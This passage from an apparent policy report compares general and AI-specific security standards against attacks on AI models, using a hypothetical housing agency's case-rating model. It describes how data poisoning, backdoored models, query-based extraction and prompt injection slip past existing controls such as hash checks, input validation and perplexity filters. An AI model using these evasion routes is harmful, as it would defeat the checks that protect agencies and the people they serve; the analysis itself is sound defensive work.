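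Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on monitoring for anomalous behaviour (8.16) and preventing data leakage (8.12). An organisation could apply these to model extraction if it thought to, but typical advice doesn't encourage this. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.15 Logging*, a guide from a vendor of compliance templates, suggests focusing on authentication, privilege elevation, system errors and access to sensitive data. A permitted user who only sends many queries may not trigger alerts based on those events.

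SP 800-53 comes closest. Its control AC-23 covers unauthorised data mining, and NIST's discussion of it suggests limiting the number and frequency of database queries to increase the work an outsider must do to reconstruct the contents. The same limits on queries to a model would be a control against extraction. But NIST wrote AC-23 for stored data and left it out of all three baselines, so a federal agency would have to choose to add it. All three standards get a partial rating.

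### Poisoning the case records

General standards handle unauthorised modifications well, such as an intruder changing records in the agency's database. Access controls make such changes harder, and under 16.6.10.C.01 agencies SHOULD log modifications to the data. False records submitted through the normal channel are harder to guard against.

Suppose an employee of a partner body files 200 invented cases over a year, all mentioning the same landlord, and closes each one as low priority. The aim is to teach the model that complaints about this landlord can wait. Access control would not block these cases, because the employee is entitled to file them.

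The GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) has controls that could apply if the records pass through a filter. Agencies SHOULD validate the data (21.3.7.C.02), for example by checking that numeric fields contain only numbers and that text has an acceptable length. They SHOULD also verify the integrity of content where applicable (21.3.13.C.02), for instance against a separately supplied hash. All 200 cases pass these checks because their fields have the right format and the false records arrive exactly as the partner sent them, so the hashes match.

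The GCSB's list of filtering techniques also includes manual inspection for suspicious content that an automated system could miss. This is a better idea, but only one in a thousand training records is a false case. Someone who read 500 random records would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one false case, and would then have to notice something odd about a plausible complaint.

In the manual, the GCSB uses "trusted source" to mean a person who approves data transfers, not the origin of training data. These approvers, such as an agency's security officers, can stop a suspicious file, but they have no special ability to tell a false housing case from a true one.

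The level of obligation also fits this attack badly. Validating all data that passes through a content filter is a MUST for information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, and a SHOULD for everything else. That makes sense if secrecy is the main concern, but a public dataset on road conditions could still be dangerous if someone poisoned it.

ISO/IEC 27001 has a control against falsifying records (5.33), and SP 800-53 has controls on information integrity (SI-7) and input validation (SI-10). These controls have the same strength and weakness as the NZISM's, so each standard gets a partial rating.

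### Importing a malicious model

The downloaded model could harm the agency through code hidden in its file, or through a backdoor in the weights. Some model formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can run code when someone loads the file. General controls are well suited to stopping hidden code. Agencies SHOULD block executables and active content at their gateways (21.3.5.C.02) and scan all content with several antivirus engines (21.3.10.C.01). The agency could also require a format that holds only numbers.

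None of these measures would reveal a backdoor, so to detect one the agency would have to rely on what it can learn about the supplier and on tests of the model's behaviour.

The most promising control is in the GCSB's *Supply Chain* (2025). Agencies SHOULD require suppliers to provide the provenance of any products or equipment (12.7.18.C.02), meaning a record of their origin, history, specification changes and supply path. Such a record would be useful for a model too. But the GCSB describes the section as guidance on acquiring equipment or services by "lease or purchase", and downloading a model for free is neither. The model's publisher has no contract with the housing agency and doesn't have to give it this record.

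Another part of the manual lets the agency avoid the subject. The GCSB leaves agencies free to follow their own acquisition guidelines for products that have no security function, such as a model that rates housing cases.

ISO/IEC 27001 has the same problem. Its control 5.21 covers the technology supply chain, and ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, describes the control's purpose as maintaining an "agreed level of security" between the parties. Someone who publishes a file on the internet has made no such agreement with the people who download it.

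Even a cooperative supplier might not help much. Kressel and colleagues point out that commercial language models are trained on huge datasets that their own vendors haven't described well. They conclude that most organisations will run models with "little or no method" of determining the risk.

Under 14.4.6.C.01, software SHOULD be reviewed or tested for vulnerabilities before production use. In practice, that often means checking its components against Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known flaws. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and the related list of weakness types suit static flaws in code but lack support for AI, whose behaviour depends on data. It also calls for new ways to score the severity of AI vulnerabilities. The housing agency could scan every library around its model,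 find no known flaws, and still miss a backdoor in the model itself.

All three standards only partly match the attacks. They cover the malicious file and some of the questions to ask a supplier, but none of the controls discussed here gives the agency a test for a backdoor.

### Inputs designed to make the model err

The GCSB recommends that developers practise "validating all inputs" (14.4.5.C.01) to ensure that an input is within expected ranges, which it says reduces the chance that malicious or erroneous input will cause unexpected results. A developer can write down the expected range for a date of birth, but almost any ordinary English is within the expected range for a free-text account of why a family needs housing.

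An attacker can send a valid request that uses a phrase they have found pushes a case up the queue, or that hides an instruction to the model in an attached letter. Limits on length and character set would stop some crude attempts, such as those that rely on invisible characters, although these limits are meant to check for something else.

SP 800-53 has a similar control in SI-10, and ISO/IEC 27001 addresses the same issue in its controls on secure coding (8.28) and security testing (8.29). The rating for all three is "none". This is the most borderline rating in the comparison, and someone who gave more weight to the words "all inputs" could reasonably choose "partial".

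The table gives the closest controls and the result.

| Attack | NZISM | ISO/IEC 27001:2022, Annex A | NIST SP 800-53 and CSF 2.0 | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 16.1.25.C.01, 16.1.27.C.02, 16.6.10.C.01, 21.1.6.C.02 | 8.3, 8.5, 8.12, 8.15, 8.24 | AC-3, AC-6, SC-28, AU-6; PR.AA-05, PR.DS-01 | Full | The thief has to get at a protected file |
| Extraction by queries | 16.6.10.C.01, 16.6.15.C.02 | 8.12, 8.15, 8.16 | AC-23, AU-6, SI-4; DE.CM-09 | Partial | Monitoring may detect it; baselines set no query limit |
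| Data poisoning | 16.6.10.C.01, 21.3.7.C.02, 21.3.13.C.02 | 5.33, 8.3, 8.15 | SI-7, SI-10; PR.DS-01 | Partial | Controls deal with tampering; plausible false records pass |
| Malicious imported model | 12.7.18.C.02, 14.4.6.C.01, 21.3.5.C.02, 21.3.10.C.01 | 5.19–5.22, 8.7, 8.29 | SR-3, SR-4, SI-3, SI-7; GV.SC, ID.RA-09 | Partial | Checks can find malicious code; a backdoor passes |
| Adversarial input | 14.4.5.C.01, 21.3.7.C.02 | 8.26, 8.28, 8.29 | SI-10, SA-11; PR.PS-06 | None | Controls check form; the attack uses well-formed input |

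The three standards get the same rating in every row, so the gaps aren't specific to New Zealand. How well the controls match an attack depends mostly on whether the attacker has to do something the organisation forbids, as a thief who copies the weights does. The charity's employee who sends too many cases is using a permission the agency granted, so the agency can distinguish the attack from ordinary work only by judging how much use is normal.

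### The case for reading the controls broadly

A defender of the existing standards could object that these ratings interpret the controls too narrowly. The GCSB tells developers to validate all inputs, which includes adversarial ones. In its 2020 discussion of SI-10, NIST warns of attackers who supply content that a program then interprets as a command. That is a fair description of prompt injection, although the term did not yet exist. False training records damage the integrity of data, which every security standard is meant to protect.

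The argument extends to risk assessment. The NZISM provides for system-specific risks and also recommends including supply chain risks in an organisation-wide assessment (12.7.14.C.01). If the housing agency uses a cloud service, it MUST conduct a risk assessment before adopting it (20.1.21.C.01), and its head or a delegate MUST formally accept the risks (20.1.21.C.04). An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can't opt out of risk assessment either. On this view, if an agency ignores poisoning, the fault lies in its risk assessment rather than in the standard.

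A general duty to protect integrity also has the practical advantage of not going out of date. Attacks on AI change quickly, so a catalogue that named each one would need constant revision. Bocacao and colleagues take a similar view of New Zealand's existing legislation.

An assessor who accepted the broad reading could recommend against accreditation until the risk assessment addressed extraction and poisoning by name. They could ask who can add training records and check a sample of the logs. They could also ask what the agency validates inputs against, and make sure that the executive who accepts the remaining risk has seen a plain-language description of these attacks. These steps would be a real improvement for many agencies.

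The assessor would find it much harder to insist on a particular result. If the housing agency said it validates inputs by checking their length and character set, it would be following the manual's own examples. If it allowed each account 10,000 queries a day, the assessor could call that too generous but couldn't cite a control with a lower figure. No control specifies how many attempted attacks a model should withstand or how many training records someone should inspect. Because most of the relevant controls are only recommendations at this level, the agency could choose not to follow them if it recorded its reasons and accepted the risk.

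Reading a standard broadly can also make it absurdly strict. Under control 21.3.11.C.03, agencies SHOULD block files that they cannot inspect. The control is listed with those for archive and container files, but an assessor could extend it to model weights. Because nobody can inspect a large model's weights well enough to rule out backdoors, that assessor could recommend blocking every large model. Another assessor might accept an antivirus scan, and the text doesn't settle which of them is right.

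The broad reading therefore supports an assessor who raises these attacks, but it is a much weaker basis for saying that an agency has to guard against them. It also depends on the assessor already knowing about the attacks. The NCSC doesn't seem to rely on this reading, since it has separate guidance on AI supply chains.

MITRE's work is the best evidence on both sides of this argument. Kressel and colleagues searched the existing SP 800-53 catalogue for controls that address the AI threats in ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attack techniques. They divided an AI system into four elements: its environment, its software platform, the model and the data. For each threat or concern, they tracked which controls apply to each element, then discussed the risk that remains. The same control often needs different guidance for different elements. For example, guidance on an integrity control would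 differ between an operating system and a training set.

Kressel and colleagues built this into NIST's Risk Management Framework, the process that US federal agencies already follow. SAFE-AI changes three of the framework's seven steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. In the preparing step, it expands four of the 18 tasks, for example by having organisations identify AI experts and reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate. Kressel and colleagues expect assessment to remain largely the same, which supports the idea that a general catalogue of controls can work for AI.

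But SAFE-AI was written on the assumption that assessors need help to read general controls this broadly. It warns that people who base their criteria on ordinary IT "may fail to address important AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities", and it includes more than 30 pages of interview questions for assessors, with answers. The broad reading works much better when it is written down, which is also the idea behind NIST's planned overlays.

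### Why published counts disagree

SAFE-AI selects controls and doesn't score a standard. Other published comparisons do produce counts, or something close to them, and these need careful handling.

Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, compared Germany's IT-Grundschutz, a detailed framework compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with AI security guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency. He listed the infrastructure, data, models and processes that each common use of AI needs, and tried to describe them using the modules in the 2023 edition of IT-Grundschutz. The modules for backups, cloud use, outsourcing and general software could be reused, but he concluded that the framework needs four new ones, on AI governance, data, models and platforms.

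Pötsch's data and model modules cover the areas that the table above rates as partial or "none", and he identified them by a different method. However, the four modules he proposes are separate documents, and two longer ones could cover the same gaps.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) rates five frameworks against ten causes of failure in government. The frameworks are the CSF 2.0, ISO/IEC 27001, the IT governance framework COBIT, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. "Full" means explicit operational controls or accountability structures, "partial" means general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" means no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, 6 are full, 23 partial and 21 none.

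We can learn little about attacks on models from these figures, because only one of the ten causes, exposure through the supply chain, overlaps with the five attacks in the table above. The others include alert fatigue, staff literacy and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A standard could stop every attack on the housing agency's model and still do badly on this list. A high rating doesn't guarantee protection either, since ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF both get "full" for the supply chain but neither gives a buyer a way to find a backdoor.

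The ratings also involve a lot of judgement, as Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge. They rate all five frameworks "partial" on unclear responsibility for employees' use of AI, then say that none of the five addresses the problem. They write that the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 27001 were designed for buying software and leave gaps when an organisation uses a model through an API, yet they still rate it "full". They also wrongly credit NIST's AI framework with an "Explain" function, which is missing from their own list of its four functions.

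A finer scale doesn't remove the problem. The Secure Controls Framework maps the NZISM's controls one by one to its own catalogue and gives each match a strength from 0 to 10. It matches three of the controls for internet telephone systems (limits on call rates, event logs and user training) to the same control, on monitoring and controlling communications at network boundaries, with a strength of 5 each time. If those scores were accurate, a firewall would meet half of the requirement for user training.

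The choice of risk list can affect a standard's score as much as the choice of rater. Kressel and colleagues reproduce NIST's list of 12 risks from generative AI, which includes environmental impacts, hateful content and invented facts. In their version, even the entry on information security concerns people who use AI to attack other systems. The NZISM would score poorly against this list for reasons unrelated to protecting a model.

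The same objection applies to the table above, in which each standard has one full match, three partial matches and one "none". Each standard covers four of the five attacks (80%) if partial matches count, but only one (20%) if they don't.

Splitting two of the rows changes both percentages, even though the judgements about the controls stay the same and the housing agency is no more or less safe. Poisoning can be split into tampering with stored records, which the standards cover fully, and submitting plausible false records, which they don't cover. The malicious model can be split into hidden code, which they cover fully, and a backdoor in the weights, which they don't cover. There are then seven attacks, with three full matches, one partial and three rated "none". The strict figure rises from 20% to 43%, and the generous one falls from 80% to 57%.

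## What standards written for AI add

General security standards cover the theft of model weights well but leave gaps for attacks that work through data, queries and imported models. Since 2024, standards bodies in several countries have written requirements or guidance specifically for AI. The Australian ISM is the most useful comparison for New Zealand because it is the same type of document as the NZISM and includes AI controls in its main catalogue.

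### How the Australian ISM acquired its AI controls

The first two AI controls are in *Information Security Manual June 2024 Changes* (2024), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. ASD usually revises the manual (ISM) every three months. Both controls applied only to applications built on large language models. ISM-1923 required developers to mitigate the threats in the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a public list. ISM-1924 required applications to evaluate the perplexity of users' prompts.

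Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *N* words, it is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ* | *w₁* … *wᵢ₋₁*) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of random characters scores far higher. ASD was concerned about adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to a forbidden request so that the model complies. Attackers often find them by automated search, and the results tend to look like gibberish. But if an applicant hides the sentence "record the roof as new" in a surveyor's report, its perplexity is ordinary.

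The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2025 changes* (2025) broadened the control to apply to all generative AI and to also cover inputs that cause "unintended behaviour". The current wording no longer mentions perplexity. It describes the threat better but makes the control harder to assess. An assessor could previously ask to see the perplexity threshold, but now has to judge whether an unspecified evaluation of prompts is good enough.

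The next release brought the largest batch of AI controls, set out in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025). ASD added eleven controls for AI development and one recommending a policy on staff use of general-purpose AI. It also withdrew ISM-1923, so compliance with the ISM no longer depends on the OWASP list, which another organisation maintains, though the list remains as further reading. The list stayed current without any work by ASD, but "mitigate the top ten" gave an assessor little to check and did nothing for models other than language models. The replacement controls on data, model files and query limits apply to AI models in general, including an insurer's pricing model.

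Later releases increasingly covered AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions. By September 2026 the ISM had about 30 controls that name AI, up from two in June 2024. ASD added most of them during the 15 months that the NZISM stayed at version 3.9.

### What the controls cover and how to check them

The table lists the controls most relevant to attacks on models. The wording is from the September 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s *Guidelines for software development* (2026), except for ISM-2113, which is in ASD's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026). ASD doesn't prescribe the checks in the last column, but an assessor could reasonably make them.

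| Control | Main attack | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-1924: evaluate prompts for adversarial inputs | Adversarial input, including prompt injection | Submit known attack prompts and see how the application responds |
| ISM-2072: store models in a non-executable format | AI supply-chain attack (hidden code) | Look at the format of the stored files |
| ISM-2085: don't expose exact confidence scores | Model extraction, adversarial input | Send a query and read the response |
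| ISM-2086: verify the source and integrity of models | AI supply-chain attack | Compare the file's hash with the publisher's and ask for a record of its origin |
| ISM-2087: verify the source and integrity of training data | Data poisoning | Trace a sample of records back to their origin |
| ISM-2088: validate and verify training data | Data poisoning | Ask which techniques the developers used and what they found |
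| ISM-2089: monitor performance and investigate anomalies | Several, if they change the metrics | Pick a past anomaly and follow what staff did about it |
| ISM-2090: limit the rate of queries | Model extraction | Send queries faster than the limit allows |
| ISM-2091: enforce resource limits | Denial of service, running up the owner's costs | Submit an oversized request |
| ISM-2103: get consent before training on organisational data | Exposure of data through a trained model | Read the supplier's contract and the product's settings |
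| ISM-2113: require human approval for high-impact actions | Prompt injection, where the model can act | Ask a test agent to make a payment |

The controls on queries fill the clearest gap in the NZISM. ASD explains that attackers who steal intellectual property by "cloning an AI model's behaviour" rely on unbounded consumption, where the owner doesn't limit how much anyone can use the model. In the housing agency example, the charity's employee sends 5,000 invented cases a day, and ISM-2090 gives an assessor a direct reason to ask whether the agency would allow that. Under ISM-2085, the agency could return "high urgency" instead of 0.8731. An extractor learns more per query from an exact score, and someone crafting an adversarial input can use it to see whether the last small change helped. ASD doesn't say how much a score must be rounded to count as inexact.

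ISM-2072 is probably the easiest control to check, because some file formats for weights can carry code and others cannot. It protects the agency from code hidden in a downloaded model, but not from a backdoor in the weights. ISM-2086 doesn't require a test for backdoors either. If a publisher releases a model with a backdoor under its own name, the model will still have a genuine source and a matching hash.

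Source and integrity checks have the same limitation for training data. The 200 false housing cases would pass both, because they came from a real partner body and nobody altered them on the way. ISM-2088 goes further by also requiring developers to ensure that the data is reliable and accurate. An assessor could use it to ask whether anyone compares a sample of cases with what happened to the families. But ASD names no validation techniques, so an agency could answer with the same checks on length and format that the GCSB suggests in the NZISM.

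ASD's explanation of these poisoning controls, under the heading on model poisoning, is about models exposing sensitive data through their output. Almost the same paragraph appears under a later heading on data exposure, where it makes more sense, so this looks like an editing mistake. An assessor who had never heard of poisoning would learn from the controls that training data needs checking, but not what an attacker might have done to it.

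The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) added ISM-2103, which deals with suppliers that train their own models on a customer's prompts and files. It therefore protects the customer's data more than any model. The release also made boards or executive committees accountable for ensuring that AI is secure, controllable and supervised by people.

In June 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommended in ISM-2113 that AI applications flag for human approval any actions their organisation defined as risky. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) instead recommends that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, such as changing privileges, disabling security controls, making financial commitments or sending data outside the system. The application should show the person the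 proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the likely consequences. If the insurer's assistant could pay claims, an attacker who got an instruction past every filter would still need a member of staff to approve the payment.

The emphasis on approval fits ASD's warning that validating, sanitising and delimiting retrieved content reduces the risk of indirect prompt injection but cannot be relied on to eliminate it. Another new control, ISM-2158, has agents treat retrieved content as untrusted throughout processing. The accompanying controls restrict an agent to the tools it needs and log everything it does with them, which limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

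Fine-tuning can bring real case records into a poorly protected development environment. An Australian control that is not specific to AI, ISM-1420, also addresses this risk. It allows production data into another environment only if that environment is at least as secure as the production environment (Australian Signals Directorate, *Guidelines for software development*, March 2026).

On the scale used earlier for general standards, the Australian ISM improves on the NZISM for most of the five attacks. Weight theft was already a full match. Extraction and data poisoning move from partial to full, because an organisation that applies the ISM's controls in their ordinary sense is acting against those attacks. A malicious imported model is still a partial match. The rating for adversarial inputs depends on the system, since ISM-1924 covers generative AI but not, for example, the insurer's model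 that rates photographs of roofs. These ratings measure coverage and are little guide to how often the controls stop an attack.

### Who has to follow the Australian controls

Australia's legal position is close to New Zealand's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (ISM, 2026) states that organisations have no legal duty to comply with it unless legislation or a lawful direction compels them. Under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, the counterpart of the PSR, government entities apply the ISM according to risk. The directorate also says its controls aren't an exhaustive list for any technology, so an agency still has to analyse its own risks.

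The AI controls in the table apply at every level from non-classified to TOP SECRET, an unusually wide reach within the catalogue. The closest NZISM control on validating data is compulsory only from CONFIDENTIAL upwards.

For systems up to SECRET, the organisation's own assessors or assessors from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) can check whether controls work as intended. Cybernion, a security vendor, tells customers that IRAP assessors will now test AI features against the new controls on systems that hold OFFICIAL: Sensitive data or above. Cybernion has an interest in this being true, but such testing is likely to follow from adding the controls to the catalogue. In New Zealand, an assessor would first have to persuade the agency that an AI-specific risk belongs in the assessment.

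Many Australian organisations follow the Essential Eight, a short list of basic measures, instead of the whole ISM. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* points out that the Essential Eight includes none of the ISM's AI controls. New Zealand's ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards would also lack AI controls, even if the GCSB copied every Australian one into the NZISM. A small agency that concentrates on those ten standards could improve its score each year without ever limiting queries to its model.

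### ISO/IEC 27090

Organisations that use ISO/IEC 27001 now have a companion standard for attacks on AI. ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It covers security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle, the consequences of those threats, and how to detect and mitigate them. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

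According to the consultancy IsecT (2026), ISO/IEC 27090 gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. These include data and model poisoning, evasion (adversarial inputs), model theft, prompt injection, and two kinds of attack that reveal information about the training data. One annex maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets at risk, and another covers federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

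The new document is guidance, so an organisation can't fail an audit against ISO/IEC 27001 simply for ignoring it. It will probably have its main effect through the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 27001 already requires. An auditor who asks why a company with a valuable model didn't consider extraction can now point to a published standard in the same family. Previously, the company could say with some justification that the standards it followed never mentioned the attack. A company could still consider extraction and accept the whole risk, because the document doesn't require any particular control.

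IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Disregarding insiders is the more serious gap for model theft and data poisoning, because an employee with access can copy a weights file or add false training records more easily than most outsiders. An organisation would therefore have to combine the standard with ordinary controls on its own staff. ISO states in its abstract that established security practices are still essential.

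### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST is explaining how to apply the existing SP 800-53 controls to AI. It announced the project in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. NIST hasn't altered earlier documents, so anyone looking for the material has to search under both names.

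The project covers five uses: adapting generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI. NIST (2026) described its method in an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST first maps the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the catalogue's moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to two examples: a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and a model that screens job applicants' CVs.

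The outline includes 11 worked examples, six of which are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that adopted them would do more than its ordinary baseline requires. But the outline doesn't change the requirement in any of the 11. It rewrites the discussion, the explanatory text under the control, in all of them and suggests a value for a parameter in one. For least privilege, for instance, the new discussion suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity, with access only to specific datasets and models.

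This makes the broad reading of general controls official, so an assessor no longer has to work out alone that a rule on information integrity might apply to a training set. However, explanatory text doesn't add a requirement, so it strengthens the assessor's argument without giving them much more authority.

Only the example on vulnerability scanning has a parameter. NIST suggests scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. The example on quality metrics comes closest to setting a standard for resistance to attack. Organisations can set their own benchmarks for how well a model resists known types of attack, and NIST doesn't expect them to deploy a model that falls short. But nothing prevents them from choosing easy benchmarks.

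Surprisingly, the outline also omits AC-23, the SP 800-53 control on data mining, from both its worked examples and its long list of further candidates, even though AC-23 is the closest match to a limit on extraction queries. NIST addresses extraction mainly through controls on exfiltration and monitoring. It said the list was incomplete and asked for suggestions, including entirely new controls, so AC-23 may still be added.

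NIST planned to release the first two drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In late October 2026, the project page still listed only the January outline for predictive AI, with no public draft of any overlay. Until more is published, the series can help an agency think about its controls, but it doesn't provide a finished list to adopt.

NIST's other project works at a higher level. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), arranges guidance on AI under the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework. This is likely to help an executive decide which parts of a security programme need attention because of AI, but it doesn't specify details such as what query limit an engineer should set. The December 2025 document was a preliminary draft, and NIST planned an initial public draft for 2026, according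 to ExecutiveGov. New Zealand's power companies may want to follow the profile's development, because advisers are already recommending the underlying framework as preparation for the proposed infrastructure rules.

### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, intending to turn it into an international standard. It took the code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in 2025 and then a full European standard, EN 304 223.

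The code and the standard share a structure of 13 principles, arranged by the stages of an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has provisions, some using "shall" (a requirement for anyone who claims to comply) and others "should" (a recommendation). The provisions assign duties to particular roles, such as the developer who builds a model, the system operator who puts it into use and the data custodian who controls the data.

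Assigning duties to roles is an advantage over general catalogues, whose supplier controls are poorly suited to models downloaded for free. Under the UK code, an organisation must be able to justify choosing a poorly documented model and must run its own evaluations of a released model before using it, whether or not it paid for the model.

Other provisions address specific attacks. Developers who offer an API to outsiders have to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. Developers who train on public data have to record where they got it, because poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all. Developers also have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. The code recommends using independent security testers and checking that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer it.

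An outsider could verify compliance with many of these provisions by reading records, but would find it harder to verify that a developer's API controls are "appropriate". That word gives developers as much discretion as the recommendations in the NZISM do. A developer could set a high query limit, document it and reasonably claim to comply.

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a buyer can make it part of a contract, so it could be useful to New Zealand as a purchasing requirement. The government has asked the NCSC to build stronger standards into procurement, and a ministry that buys an AI service has no control over how the supplier trained the model. Most suppliers are overseas, and citing an existing standard in a contract would be easier than writing a new set of requirements for them.

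### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union is the only jurisdiction in this comparison to make protection against AI-specific attacks a general legal duty. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention model theft by name, though attacks on confidentiality can include it.

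The duty depends on how the model is used. A European agency that used AI to decide who gets public housing assistance would probably be running a high-risk system, and if it had built the system itself, it would also have the provider's duties. A home insurer's pricing model probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the Act's list includes models that price life and health insurance but not home insurance. Article 15 would then not require the insurer to protect the model from being copied by a competitor. A separate article requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule on weight theft.

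Article 15 is too general for an engineer to test against. The Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Once the European Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can use another method, but they have to show that it is good enough. Following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity, because it isn't a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal.

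Delays to the standards have affected the law. Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, including those in public services, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, largely because the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and the Council backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fines for providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

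For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, even this law relies on the provider to check its own system and declare that it conforms. An independent audit under the Australian ISM could therefore be more thorough than the European procedure, although the ISM has no comparable fines.

### What the documents have in common

The comparison below covers how binding each document is, whether anyone can test compliance, and whether it sets a measurable level of resistance to attack.

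| Document | Binding force | Can someone test compliance? | Measurable level of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian ISM | Government policy, applied according to risk; voluntary for others | Mostly, by checking that a measure exists and works | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary guidance | No requirements to test against | None |
| NIST overlays | Unfinished; organisations choose what applies | Partly | Each organisation sets its own |
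| Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary draft | Only against broad outcomes | None |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Partly, through records and tests | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, with delayed application | Depends largely on prEN 18282 | The provider declares its own |

None of these documents sets a minimum level of resistance to attack that every model must reach. The AI Act comes closest to making resistance visible, because it requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they have tested and that users can expect. The Commission is also supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Buyers could then at least compare products whose makers used similar tests.

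In the September 2026 release that tightened human approval for AI, ASD also recommended penetration tests at least every six months and a four-hour limit on certain network encryption associations. It gave no number for queries to a model. A reasonable explanation is that the strictness of a query limit depends on how many accounts an attacker controls, which ASD can't know when it writes a national catalogue. Suppose the housing agency allows each of its 30 partners 200 cases a day, four times the normal use. One dishonest partner would need 1,000 days to collect 200,000 answers, but someone with access to all 30 accounts would need 34.

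A measurable requirement for adversarial inputs would look different. Testers could take a set of genuine inputs, run a named attack that may change each one by at most *ε*, and report the share that the model still gets right:

*R*(*ε*) = share of test inputs *x* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) is correct for every *δ* the attack finds with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

A standard could then require, say, *R*(*ε*) ≥ 90%. Researchers use measures like this for image models, but they are hard to turn into a general rule. Nobody has agreed on an *ε* for a letter about emergency housing, where one added sentence can be a small change or a decisive one. The score also holds only for the attack the testers used.

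These are good reasons to leave a universal pass mark out of a standard, but weaker reasons to leave out measurement altogether. A standard could require an organisation to name the attacks it tried, record the results, and repeat the tests when the model or the known attacks change. NIST's draft text on quality metrics points in this direction. An assessor could then examine the test results as well as check that a filter exists, and the executive who accepts the remaining risk would know roughly how large it is.

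### Separate standards or additions to existing ones

Supporters of separate AI standards can argue that some gaps have no existing control to adapt. Pötsch concluded that Germany's IT-Grundschutz needed four new modules for AI, and rewriting a malware control's explanation won't produce a test for backdoors. A separate standard can also cover a model's life cycle across several organisations, as EN 304 223 does. The developers who most need to guard against poisoning may work for a company that has never consulted a government security manual. A law such as the AI Act also needs a standard for the AI system itself, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 concerns the organisation that runs it.

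The main argument for overlays is that agencies can apply them using the assessors, accreditation procedures and executives who sign for risks that they already have under the general catalogues, without creating a second compliance process. Overlays also keep AI security connected to ordinary security, which matters because a developer could follow an AI standard's advice on poisoning and still lose the weights to an intruder with a stolen password. In New Zealand, Bocacao and colleagues already object that agencies have to work through too many overlapping documents, and IDM advises organisations not to create "another isolated AI checklist".

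NIST's overlays assume that the moderate baseline is already in place, so an organisation that hasn't implemented it would be adding AI measures to an incomplete set of controls. Overlays are also limited by the catalogue of controls they draw on. If no control in the catalogue limits queries to a model, better explanations of the other controls can only partly make up for that.

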